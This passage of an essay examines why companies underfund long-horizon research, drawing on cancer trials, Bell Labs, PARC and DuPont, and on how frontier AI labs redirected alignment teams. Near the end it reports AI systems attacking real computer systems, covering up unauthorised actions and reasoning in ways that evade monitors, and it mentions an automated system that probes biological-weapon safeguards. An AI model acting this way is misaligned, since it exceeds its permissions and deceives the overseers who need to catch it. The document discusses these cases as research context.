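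Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials to see whether companies react to delay more than society would. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. The private effect is therefore about 50% larger than the public one, though the paper reports about 35% because it divides the difference by the private figure. About 120 trials with a known funder lasted more than 20 years, and essentially all of them had public money. Regulators had approved six products to prevent cancer, and each had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

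Budish and colleagues estimated how much survival would have improved between 1973 and 2003 if other cancers had had lags as short as those of blood cancers. On average, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher, or about 1.07 extra years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, the loss comes to 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each (95% confidence interval: $7 billion to $172 billion). The estimate includes the benefit of getting any drug sooner, so it overstates the loss from the bias itself.

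The study also cannot separate impatience from the effect of patents, and it lacks funding data for about half the trials. Public funders may be filling gaps that companies leave, so the comparison may not show what those funders would do on their own. Still, the three kinds of evidence support one another, and the public record on trials longer than 20 years is hard to explain if companies are as patient as everyone else.

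### When rivals can use the science

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, studied the other half of the theory, the share of value that a company captures. They collected about 800,000 scientific articles by 3,807 listed American manufacturing companies between 1980 and 2015. They treated a patent's citation of one of these articles as a sign that the inventor had used the science. This let them distinguish a company's use of its own research from its rivals' use of it, with more weight given to companies that sold similar products.

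A company published more if its own patents had cited its science, and less if its rivals' patents had. Its scientific articles also added less to its market value when rivals used them. In the main estimates, about 0.6 additional citations from a company's own patents offset the effect of one from a direct rival's patents.

Companies whose patents cited their own articles from the previous five years went on to publish more, but those whose patents cited older articles did not. Managers seem to reward science that has recently proved useful. A programme that takes 25 years to pay off would have to survive for a long time before it could produce such evidence.

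Arora and colleagues do not claim that these relationships are causal, but they did try to isolate the effect of rivals. They used differences in tax credits, which change how much rivals invent for reasons unrelated to the quality of the original science. With this method, the estimated negative effect was larger. However, publications are an imperfect measure of research, because a company worried about its rivals may continue its research but stop publishing it. In these data, that looks the same as doing less science.

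Companies increasingly use their rivals' science. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), companies' patents in 1990 were about as likely to cite their own science as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's. This may help explain why research has become a smaller share of corporate research and development.

Some economists think spillovers can also encourage research, because a company needs its own scientists to understand what others have discovered. That is a good reason to employ a few theorists who follow the field, but a weaker reason to fund an entire 25-year programme, since the company can learn from one that somebody else funds.

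Industry structure also affects how much companies invest in research. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, reports that American companies between the world wars were more likely to invest in science if they were large and had few competitors. Such companies could keep more of the benefit. But Arrow showed that a monopolist can have less reason to invent than a company that faces competition, because part of the profit from the invention replaces profit the monopolist already earns. Few companies develop frontier AI, but they compete hard, so none can count on keeping a discovery to itself.

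### Are listed companies more impatient?

People often blame the stock market for corporate impatience. Managers whose pay or jobs depend on the share price may cut research to improve this year's earnings, especially if investors cannot see what they have cut.

Against this, the forum post *r and d is a huge externality* argues that owners have good reason to care about the distant future even if they plan to sell soon. The price they get depends on what buyers expect the company to earn later, so a promising 25-year project should raise it today. But this works only if buyers can tell the project is promising. They can judge a new drug by its trial results, but they have very little to go on with a half-finished theory of corrigibility, and they face Arrow's problem that information is hard to value from outside.

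The evidence is mixed. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the market happens to fall soon after they file, which let Bernstein separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. After listing, companies' own patents became less influential and they lost some of their best inventors, but they also bought more technology from outside. Budish and colleagues point out that Bernstein had no direct measure of how long the research took to reach the market.

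In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones. The listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, particularly in industries where share prices react strongly to news about earnings. This is evidence of impatience, but it concerns investment in general, not research.

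Naomi Feldman and colleagues used US tax returns and reached a different conclusion in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021). In their data, listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research and development, and companies shifted their investment towards research after going public. Selling shares raises money for risky projects that a bank would not lend against.

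These findings are compatible because a company might spend more on research after listing while its most original researchers leave and the remaining work becomes more conventional. Losing those researchers could harm long-horizon alignment research more than losing some of the budget. A frontier AI company that goes public could therefore report a growing alignment budget while its long-horizon work declines.

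### Which alignment research a company will pay for

The evidence above comes from other industries, but the theory predicts fairly clearly that companies will pay for alignment work that soon makes their own products safer to sell. Customers notice if an AI agent deletes files they told it to leave alone or claims to have finished a task it abandoned, so training that prevents this pays off within months. Better tests before release and tools that monitor a model while it runs also pay off within months, because they help a company avoid expensive failures.

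A company would capture only part of the benefit of methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It could give its automated researchers more to do if it could trust them. But it has less reason to ask whether the same methods will still work several generations of AI systems later, when the answer may matter most to everyone else.

The largest benefit of alignment research is a lower chance of catastrophe, and almost all of that benefit spills over to people outside the company that does the research. Companies don't get paid for preventing a disaster, and if one happens, a company can lose only what it has, however much harm other people suffer. The theoretical work described earlier, such as finding a sound definition of corrigibility or proving that some safety property is impossible, mostly benefits others too. An impossibility proof could save every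 other laboratory years of wasted effort without improving any product.

Companies can keep more of the benefit from some kinds of mechanistic interpretability work than from others. Anthropic kept much of the benefit when its researchers used interpretability to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a complete account of how neural networks work would help every company that trains them, and competitors of the company that produced it might well use it first.

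Alignment differs in one respect from the science that Arora and colleagues studied. A company may want its rivals to use its safety research, since an accident at one company could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. This gives the company a reason to publish what it has already found, but not much reason to pay for the research in the first place, because it would benefit just as much if a rival paid. And if a method also makes models more useful, publishing it helps rivals win customers, so the company again has a reason to keep it secret.

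Changing patent law would probably do little, since many of the most important results would be definitions and theorems, not products. Secrecy protects them only until researchers move to other companies or someone elsewhere works out the same idea. The longer a programme runs, the more of its results are likely to leak before it pays off, so the share *a* falls as *T* rises, much as it does for a drug whose patent runs down during trials.

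The cancer study suggests that finding good early measures of progress is one way to draw companies in. The Framingham Heart Study, a US government-funded project that followed people for decades, identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Drug companies could then test whether treatments lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting to see whether they reduced deaths. An alignment measure that reliably predicted the behavior of much more capable systems might shorten the payoff lag in the same way.

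Finding such a measure is also long-horizon research, and it would benefit every company. A bad measure could also do harm by directing money to work that improves only the score. In prostate cancer, levels of a protein called PSA rise with the extent of the disease, but lowering them does not necessarily help patients live longer. Google DeepMind's accuracy scores for sparse autoencoders had a similar weakness.

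If each researcher on Soares's team of 40 costs £300,000 a year, the team costs £12 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, a company that funds the team for five years breaks even if it captures £78 million of value at the end. If the programme takes 25 years, the company has to capture about £1.34 billion. If it expects to keep only 1% of the total benefit, the result of the 25-year programme must be worth about £134 billion to the world, and more if the programme might fail.

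Preventing a catastrophe could easily be worth that much, and £12 million a year is a small sum for a frontier AI company. Its leaders can pay for the work if they believe in it, whether or not it earns the money back. But the programme then depends on what those leaders believe and on their staying in charge for 25 years.

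## What made the great industrial laboratories possible, and why did they shrink?

Some companies have nevertheless funded research with no foreseeable product through several changes of leadership. The most famous example is Bell Labs, which the American telephone company AT&T set up in 1925. Its staff invented the transistor and the solar cell, Claude Shannon developed information theory there, and 14 of its alumni won Nobel Prizes.

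### Bell Labs and the telephone bill

AT&T's telephone customers in effect paid for Bell Labs through their bills. AT&T controlled the Bell System, a regulated monopoly that ran most of the American telephone network through local operating companies. The first of these companies had signed contracts with AT&T to use Bell's patents, and their successors took over the obligations as the companies merged, according to *Western Electric*, an account from the time of the Bell System. The resulting licence fees came to support research. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) explains that most of the operating companies paid a share of their service revenue towards Bell Labs, and that state regulators approved the charge. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* puts the cost of research and development at Bell Labs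 and Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, at a few pennies of every dollar spent on toll calls.

AT&T was so large that a small share of its revenue paid for a lot of research. IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs* puts AT&T's 1974 revenue at about 1.4% of US GDP, and Bell Labs' spending on non-military research and development at roughly 2% of that revenue. That spending was therefore about 0.028% of GDP, which would be about $8.4 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

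Only roughly one in twenty Bell Labs employees did research in the narrow sense. The laboratory had more than 25,000 staff in 1982, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, and the National Research Council cites a count of about 1,200 researchers across the Bell companies in 1981. Most of the other staff developed equipment and software for the network, so the researchers had colleagues nearby who could use their findings.

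AT&T's monopoly removed several of the usual reasons to underinvest in research. The company could expect to still be running the network in 25 years, and no rival could use a discovery to take its customers. It also stood to gain more than anyone else from a general theory of communication, because it owned most of the lines. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) adds that the network never stopped producing new problems to solve. Engineers had to get a call from New York to London, then carry a million such calls a day, then work out how to bill for them.

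The same monopoly let AT&T delay using the results. In a reply to the Physics Today letter, the historian Orville Butler (2010) wrote that AT&T often delayed its laboratory's inventions, spreading out their introduction so that disruptive ones would earn an adequate return. The National Research Council likewise found that the Bell System adopted some of the laboratory's technologies very slowly or not at all. This is a drawback in a model for alignment research, because a host with no competitors might finish a 25-year programme and then be slow to apply it.

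### What the courts changed

In 1949 the US government brought an antitrust suit against AT&T, which the two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge to any American company. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) puts the number at 7,820, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. PBS describes the obligation as licensing for reasonable royalties, but that rule applied to later patents. The decree also kept AT&T out of most other businesses, so it could not sell computer products such as Unix, the operating system its researchers wrote in the 1970s.

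Other companies benefited from this. Arora and colleagues cite an estimate by Watzinger and others that inventions building on Bell's patents increased by 14% on average, and by 21% outside telecommunications. Young and small companies accounted for the increase. Within telecommunications, where the Bell System could still shut competitors out, the number of these inventions did not change significantly.

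Bell Labs kept growing after AT&T had to share so much of the benefit of its research, reaching 15,000 people by the late 1960s and more than 25,000 by 1982. The theory of underinvestment predicts that AT&T would have cut its research instead. But telephone service funded the lab, so giving inventions away hardly affected its budget. Arora and colleagues suggest that research also helped protect AT&T from harsher antitrust action, since a monopoly that had given the country the transistor was harder to attack.

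That insurance ended in 1984, when a second antitrust case broke up the Bell System. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, but it lost the local operating companies and the licence fees they had paid. The seven new regional companies put their research money into their own laboratory, Bellcore, which they had agreed to fund for only about five to seven years. They later sold it to SAIC, a contractor, and Bellcore had to find other customers and radically change its research.

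AT&T still set aside part of its own revenue for Bell Labs, but it now had to compete with MCI and Sprint for long-distance customers. Bell Labs, Bellcore and their offshoots together employed about 1,920 researchers in 1997, up from 1,200 in 1981. Yet the National Research Council dates the decline of long-term, open-ended research at Bell Labs from AT&T's break-up. *Industrial R&D in transition* (Anderson and Butler, 2009), which draws on interviews with more than 130 people at 15 companies, describes a laboratory that by the 1990s had to contribute to AT&T's short-term returns. This was a redirection, because the researchers kept their jobs while their work moved towards shorter payoff lags.

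In 1996 AT&T split again. Its equipment business became Lucent, which took the Bell Labs name and most of the staff, while about a quarter of the research side went to a new AT&T Labs. A manager told the historians Anderson and Butler that this was "a very exciting time", because Lucent made devices and its physicists' work was now relevant to the company. But Lucent funded them at about 1% of revenue, and its revenue soon began to fall. By 2003 the laboratory had cut its staff by about a third. Six years later, five of the eight Lucent physicists the historians had interviewed had moved to other jobs, and a sixth had retired.

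Lucent's scientific papers per year fell by 47% between the 1990s and the 2000s, but by only 9% relative to its R&D spending. The decline seems to have come more from the company shrinking than from any change of policy. Funding research with a fixed percentage of revenue had looked stable at AT&T because the regulated monopoly's revenue was stable.

Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined company a decade later. In August 2026 Marcus Weldon, who ran Bell Labs from 2013 to 2021, estimated that its staff had fallen from 1,200 when he left to nearly half that. He called this "both shocking and unprecedented", according to The Mobile Network's *Nokia rejects criticism from former Bell Labs President* (2026). The Norwegian site Digi.no reported his complaint that Nokia undervalued work that can take many years to become a product.

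Nokia rejects the criticism and says Bell Labs remains central to its plans for AI and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Fierce Network's *Nokia defends Bell Labs future after ex-chief blasts cuts* notes that the company was already planning to cut up to 14,000 jobs by the end of 2026. At Lucent's rate of 1%, Nokia's annual sales of €19.9 billion would pay for about €200 million of research a year.

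### Xerox, IBM and DuPont

Other famous laboratories declined without a court order. Xerox could afford its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) because it had monopolised photocopying for two decades. In the 1970s PARC's researchers built the first personal computer with a graphical user interface, the laser printer and Ethernet. Xerox made a great deal of money from the laser printer, which was close to its existing business, and this paid for the laboratory for a time. Apple and Microsoft got most of the benefit from the other inventions. Arora and colleagues point out that much of PARC's work began in a government-funded group at the Stanford Research Institute.

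PARC's best ideas suited a company other than Xerox, its owner. Xerox also discouraged experiments at the businesses that left PARC by pressing them to find uses close to its own products. Xerox made PARC a separate company in 2002 and donated it to SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, in 2023.

IBM's laboratories changed because the company nearly collapsed in the early 1990s. A physicist there told Anderson and Butler that the number of physical scientists had since fallen to about a third of its earlier level. Those who stayed had to have a "story" about how their work might one day matter to IBM. The practical use could be very distant, so Charles Bennett's theoretical work on quantum computing qualified. Wladawsky-Berger (2007), who had directed computer science at IBM Research, believed the laboratories survived only because they had become more relevant to the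 business before the crisis.

The numbers for IBM are less clear than this history suggests. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi report that IBM's scientific papers rose from 594 in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992 and then fell to 602 in 2006, while its patents more than quadrupled between 1992 and 2006. But from 1989 IBM's scientists had to earn 25–50% of the "points" in its reward system through patents, so some may have patented work they would once have published. The 2019 study, which shares three authors with this one, found that IBM's annual papers fell by only 9% between the 1990s and the 2000s, evidently in large part because it matched papers to companies differently.

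DuPont shows how investor pressure can close a laboratory. The company began its research organisation in 1903, and its chemists' work on polymers led to nylon. In the 1960s its central laboratory published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. DuPont closed the laboratory in January 2016, merging it with the engineering division, after pressure from the activist investor Nelson Peltz.

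The decline began before Peltz's involvement. DuPont started to stress the business potential of its research in the 1990s, and two decades of this shift had changed the laboratory's work before the company cancelled it. DuPont's scientists published 749 papers in 1994 and 245 in 2015, and its annual patents more than doubled between 1994 and 2012, according to Arora and Belenzon (2023).

### How far companies withdrew from science

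These stories could simply be the ones people remember, so Arora and colleagues compile three broader measures of how corporate research changed in the United States.

| Measure | Change | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and applied research as a share of business R&D spending | About 30% in 1985, under 20% in 2015 | How companies divide their money between research and product development |
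| Scientific papers per listed company | Down 20% a decade from 1980 to 2006 | How much science companies both do and publish |
| Fortune 500 companies' share of R&D 100 awards | 41% in 1971, 6% in 2006 | How often prize-winning new technologies come from the largest companies |

The first measure can fall even if companies don't cut research. Their spending on research grew in the 1980s and barely changed between 1990 and 2010, while their spending on development kept rising. The figures also depend on how companies themselves distinguish research from development.

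Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched about 450,000 papers to more than 4,000 listed companies. They also followed the same companies over time, so that newly listed companies that never published would not lower the average. Within those companies, papers fell by about 20% a decade, which compounds to 44% over 26 years. The fall was 25% a decade among companies that had published in the early 1980s. Papers in the most influential journals fell by about a third, while those in the least influential hardly changed.

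The best explanation for the decline in corporate publishing is that companies gained less from doing science themselves, even though science remained useful. Investors and acquirers came to pay less for a company's scientific record, while patents held their value and new ones drew on science as much as before. If companies had kept doing the same research but stopped publishing it because publishing had become riskier, their existing records should have become more valuable, because they would have been harder to replace. The same would be true if research had become more expensive.

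The awards are the weakest evidence about research. A trade magazine gives them each year to 100 notable new technologies, and a small company can win with a product based on a university's discovery. Large companies' share of the awards may have fallen because others improved. But the awards fit a pattern in which large companies increasingly find inventions elsewhere. In a survey of American companies that had introduced new products between 2007 and 2009, 49% said their most important new product came from an outside source.

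Drug and biotechnology companies are the main exception. In the life sciences, the number of papers per patent rose from about one in the 1980s to between three and five later, while in computing and electronics it fell by more than half. However, several large drug companies published less relative to their growing research budgets, so even in this sector the trend depends on the measure.

### Why companies withdrew

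The conditions that created the laboratories help explain their decline. In the late nineteenth century, large American companies mostly bought their inventions. As technology became more scientific, this stopped working well. DuPont bought British patents on viscose rayon in the 1910s but lacked the knowledge to use them, and had to form a joint venture with a British manufacturer. American universities were still weak in many fields, and Arora and Belenzon found that companies in the 1920s and 1930s were most inclined to invest in science where universities lagged.

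Universities later caught up. Their share of all US research rose from 23.8% in 1985 to 33.6% in 2015, and from 1980 the law let them own and license inventions made with federal money. A company that could hire the graduates, license the patents or buy the start-up had less need for its own laboratory. Arora and colleagues doubt that universities fully replaced the work of corporate laboratories, which could apply many disciplines and expensive equipment to one practical problem. They cite a comparison of papers reporting the same discovery, in which patents were 23% more likely to cite the company's paper than the university's.

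Antitrust policy both helped and hurt corporate research. From the 1930s to the 1970s, strict enforcement made it hard for a large company to grow by buying others, so it often had to invent new products. DuPont expanded its research in the late 1940s partly for this reason. When enforcement loosened in the 1980s, buying another company became an easier way to grow. But strict enforcement also broke up the Bell System. Stricter antitrust policy today might push some companies towards research but destroy the profits that fund it at others.

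Pressure from the stock market was probably not the main cause of the decline. If it had been, companies without public shareholders should have escaped, but Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that papers declined at about the same rate in private European companies as in listed ones between 1997 and 2007. Investors did become less patient in one sense, since by 2010 they held American shares for only about four months on average. According to a former research director, IBM played down its own researchers' Nobel-winning invention, the scanning tunnelling microscope, for fear that its share price would fall.

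Competition and shorter product cycles explain more of the decline. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, compared two discoveries made 50 years apart. Chester Carlson invented xerography in 1937, and when Xerox brought it to market in 1950, others had shown so little interest that the company could patent a whole range of related techniques. When IBM's researchers announced high-temperature superconductivity in 1987, groups at other laboratories and universities made important further discoveries within weeks, so IBM would have had to share any profits with them.

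From the 1980s, investors also pressed companies to sell unrelated businesses, which left them with fewer ways to use a surprising discovery. And the US government stopped rewarding research as reliably. During the Cold War, companies that proved their technology in a research contract could often expect a large order without having to compete for it. Arora and Belenzon report that such non-competitive purchases fell from nearly 60% of federal contracts in 1980 to about 30% by the mid-1990s.

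The life sciences offer a rough test of these explanations. Drug companies also had impatient shareholders, and they could buy plenty of research from universities, as federal biomedical funding grew from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015. Yet they published more. They differed from other companies because patents protect drugs unusually well, and because regulators and doctors want published evidence before they accept a new drug. This suggests that how much of the value of its research a company can keep matters more than impatience or the growth of universities. If so, companies are less likely to sustain work on alignment theory, which has neither advantage.

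### Did the laboratories pay?

A company may also close a laboratory because it was never worth its cost. Knott and Vinokurova (2021) tested this in an early draft of *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, using directories of American laboratories from 1975 to 1997. They were surprised to find that central laboratories, which reported to the corporation rather than to a division, had not disappeared. The share of listed R&D-performing companies with one rose from about 15% in 1975 to 35% in 1995.

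Knott and Vinokurova then measured each company's R&D productivity as the percentage by which its revenue rises when it spends 1% more on R&D and changes nothing else. The average was about 0.11. Companies with laboratories differed in other ways, so they compared them with companies without laboratories that were similar in size, age, R&D spending and patenting. Having a laboratory lowered the figure by 0.004, or 3.5% of the average, which they considered negligible.

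*The Report of Corporate Research Labs' Death Was an Exaggeration*, which appears to be later work on the same question, uses directories going back to 1921. Its abstract reports that laboratories grew in number and size over the century, and that companies with them were 4.7–11% less productive in their R&D. *The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity* finds a smaller effect, 4.3%. It also compares a more productive and a less productive company in each of three industries, and finds that all three less productive companies had an insular laboratory.

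The growing number of laboratories is consistent with the fall in corporate science, because more companies could have had laboratories while the old ones turned to shorter projects. In 1997, companies with laboratories were on average half as large as those without and 40% younger, so few of them resembled AT&T. Papers and spending are also better evidence of what people do in a laboratory than a directory, which records that it exists.

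The productivity test is a weak way to judge long-horizon research. It counts only revenue that reaches the company itself, so PARC would score badly however much Apple and Microsoft earned from its ideas. The 2021 draft also had only 22 years of data, so it could not have detected a benefit that took 25 years to arrive. But managers care about their own company's revenue, which the test does measure, and it gives them little reason to believe that a central laboratory will raise it.

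### Too close or too far away

Arora and colleagues describe a dilemma behind much of this history. Long research projects have few milestones that mean anything to non-experts, so they survive inside a company only if someone shields them from the demands of its business divisions. But researchers shielded this way lose touch with the business, and managers begin to question their purpose. Arora and colleagues think managers are afraid of creating another PARC or another "Purity Hall", the nickname of DuPont's laboratory for fundamental research.

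From 1946, General Electric (GE) funded its central laboratory through a charge on every business unit, and the laboratory's director could spend most of the money as he liked. One researcher told Anderson and Butler that his first manager had spent 30 years at GE without visiting a business division. By 1986 the units were asking why they should pay for a laboratory that did nothing for them.

The laboratory's new head, Walter Robb, feared that GE's business units would persuade the company to close it. He arranged for GE to cover the laboratory's overheads, about a quarter of its budget, and made researchers get all their project money from the units. GE was increasingly profitable and did not cut the laboratory's total budget, but projects became smaller and shorter. After 2001 a new chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, decided that GE was doing too much short-term work, and by 2003 the units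 were paying for only 50–60% of the research. A 25-year programme that began in 1980 would have lost its secure funding in its sixth year and might have recovered some of it in its twenty-third.

The charge at GE resembled the one that funded Bell Labs, but GE's business units had much more power to object to it than AT&T's operating companies did. The operating companies had no competitors, and their regulators had approved the fee. GE's units had to report a profit, which the charge reduced.

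Some companies tried to protect a little freedom for scientists in otherwise practical laboratories. 3M, Corning, Agilent and Kodak formally let scientists spend 10% or 15% of their time on projects nobody had approved. This can keep work on an idea going, but at 15% a scientist needs almost seven years to do one year of full-time work.

Odlyzko thought Bell Labs kept the right distance from its parent company's business. Its researchers knew the telephone company's real problems well enough to avoid pointless ones, but still had time for long-term work. Few companies can copy this arrangement deliberately, because it depended on AT&T's steady income. IBM tied its research more closely to its business when money ran short.

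Microsoft Research, founded in 1991, has done better than most. Arora and colleagues compared it with research at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Netflix, and found that scientific papers relative to sales fell at all five between 1992 and 2015, but not at Microsoft. Microsoft's record shows that a large, fast-growing company need not publish less science per dollar of sales. The measure does not show how many of the papers came from work with a payoff lag of ten years or more.

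In *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs* (2017), Dahlia Malkhi thought the most important factors in whether such laboratories survive were the parent company's success, its needs, and how much it values technical excellence. Microsoft had enormous profits from Windows and Office, and its products were varied enough to use many kinds of computer science. In these respects it was more like AT&T than Lucent.

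Malkhi ran her group at the software company VMware on principles borrowed from Roy Levin, who had led Microsoft's research laboratory in Silicon Valley. Microsoft closed that laboratory in 2014 during company-wide job cuts, though Microsoft Research as a whole continued.

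## Have AI companies kept long-horizon alignment research going?

Frontier AI companies have had alignment teams for only a few years, so nobody knows whether they could sustain one for 25. But several of these teams had goals well beyond improving the next product, and their history gives some idea of how likely such a team is to be cancelled or redirected in a given year.

The companies have advantages as hosts. Their researchers can look inside the newest models, while outsiders mostly study smaller, open ones. The companies also have far more computing power than universities, and pay better. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways past the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of safeguards.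 The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and did in a day or two what had taken people weeks or months. This is short-term work, but few outside groups could have done it.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, about two hours' revenue could pay the 40-person team described earlier for a year. If a company like this drops a long programme, it probably wants the computing power or the researchers for something else, or has stopped believing in the work.

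### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it on a great deal of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four years is too short to count as long-horizon research, so this promise should have been easier to keep than most that a 25-year programme would need.

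The promise was also smaller than it sounded. The amount of computing power was fixed in 2023, while OpenAI's total kept growing. If that total had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two. The team apparently never got even that amount. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

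The team produced a promising result less than six months after it formed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a weak supervisor could train a much stronger model, as people would have to do with AI more capable than themselves. A model at the level of GPT-2 labeled the training examples for GPT-4 and made some mistakes. With a method that reinforced GPT-4's confident answers even when they contradicted the labels, GPT-4 performed about as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor. The method worked poorly on some other tasks.

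Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would integrate the work into its other research. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the company's alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. Leike had already gone there to work on similar problems, so some of the research continued at another company.

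OpenAI later closed two other teams with related aims. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI, and in early 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission inside and outside OpenAI. Neither was mainly a technical research group, so their closure is weak evidence about alignment research itself. OpenAI still does such research, much of it on current models. For example, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

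### Google DeepMind and the end of full reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept its people and its subject but changed its goal. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". It now starts with a problem that matters for developing very capable AI safely, checks that interpretability researchers are well placed to help, and measures progress on a task with a checkable outcome.

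The team made the change largely because of disappointing results. It had published negative findings on sparse autoencoders months before the announcement. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had also told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no way to deeply and reliably understand what AI systems are thinking. Nanda had been one of the field's best-known advocates, and the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds within about five years.

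In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda presented the new approach as a way to work on safety problems in today's models. Earlier models were too weak to show many of the behaviours that worry alignment researchers, so there was less to gain from studying them directly. This is a reason to favour research that produces results sooner, even if the long-term research is going well.

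*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the new measures of progress will crowd out understanding. Pragmatic researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but they have to compete with methods that only look at its outputs. Projects survive if they outperform those methods, whether or not they explain anything. If the argument is right, the shift to pragmatic research will be hard to reverse, because it will produce few of the partial explanations that a later attempt at full reverse-engineering could build on.

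Still, the field continued after one team changed its mind. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers were working on that agenda. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gave an estimate of 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability. Both estimates are rough and include people at universities and nonprofits.

### Anthropic makes a similar change

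Anthropic listed mechanistic interpretability among the research it was most excited about in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an early statement of its plans. For years, its interpretability team's main goal was full reverse-engineering. In the year before Lindsey announced the change on 3 December 2026, the team shifted towards work that should help within 18 months.

His reasons mostly concern problems that Anthropic already has. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability can help them find out. Developers also rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. If models keep improving at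 this, developers will need a way to monitor the models' internal activity.

Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to find, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is building monitors on these translation tools and using them on its own models, though the team does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the translator can report thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace its explanation back to the activity that produced it.

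A paper from four months earlier shows how far researchers still were from the original goal. To reverse-engineer a network fully, they would like to know how each component affects every other. But components share a limited number of channels, so the calculation shows strong connections between some that are unrelated. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these false connections in a model with one layer, whereas large models have many. They scored each connection by how much it affected the model's output and whether that effect was helpful. Anthropic had worked on interpretability for about five years by then, and researchers had only recently become able to point to specific false connections in a trained model.

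A company might reasonably read this as a sign to stop. But a funder should also expect slow progress on basic questions in the early years of a serial programme, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a programme is failing or just at an early stage. The team has stopped making full decomposition its main goal, but it still plans basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

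### Meta's research cuts

Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) is a useful comparison because its work was mostly not about alignment. The company founded it in 2013 under Yann LeCun, and it published widely on subjects with no obvious connection to Facebook. In 2023 Meta disbanded a FAIR team of about a dozen scientists who used AI to predict protein structures. According to the Financial Times, this was part of a shift towards AI that could make money.

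In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including jobs at FAIR and in product and infrastructure teams. It spared TBD Lab, the new group building its most advanced models, and kept hiring for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The following month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company for his long-term research on AI that learns how the physical world works.

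Meta had fallen behind its rivals and wanted better models quickly. FAIR's researchers had not announced that their agenda had failed, and FAIR had no growing safety need to turn to. FAIR's case is closer to the decline of the older industrial laboratories than to the changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Commercial pressure or poor results?

One explanation for this is that commercial pressure shortened the companies' research horizons. Another is that their long-term agendas produced poor results while immediate safety needs grew. The two explanations lead to different predictions about which work ends and what happens to the people who did it.

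If commercial pressure is the cause, we would expect companies to cut even promising long-term work and move its resources to products. Superalignment fits this well. It had a good early result, its leader complained of too little computing power, and OpenAI was releasing products quickly. But Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, so the team might have lost influence even without commercial pressure.

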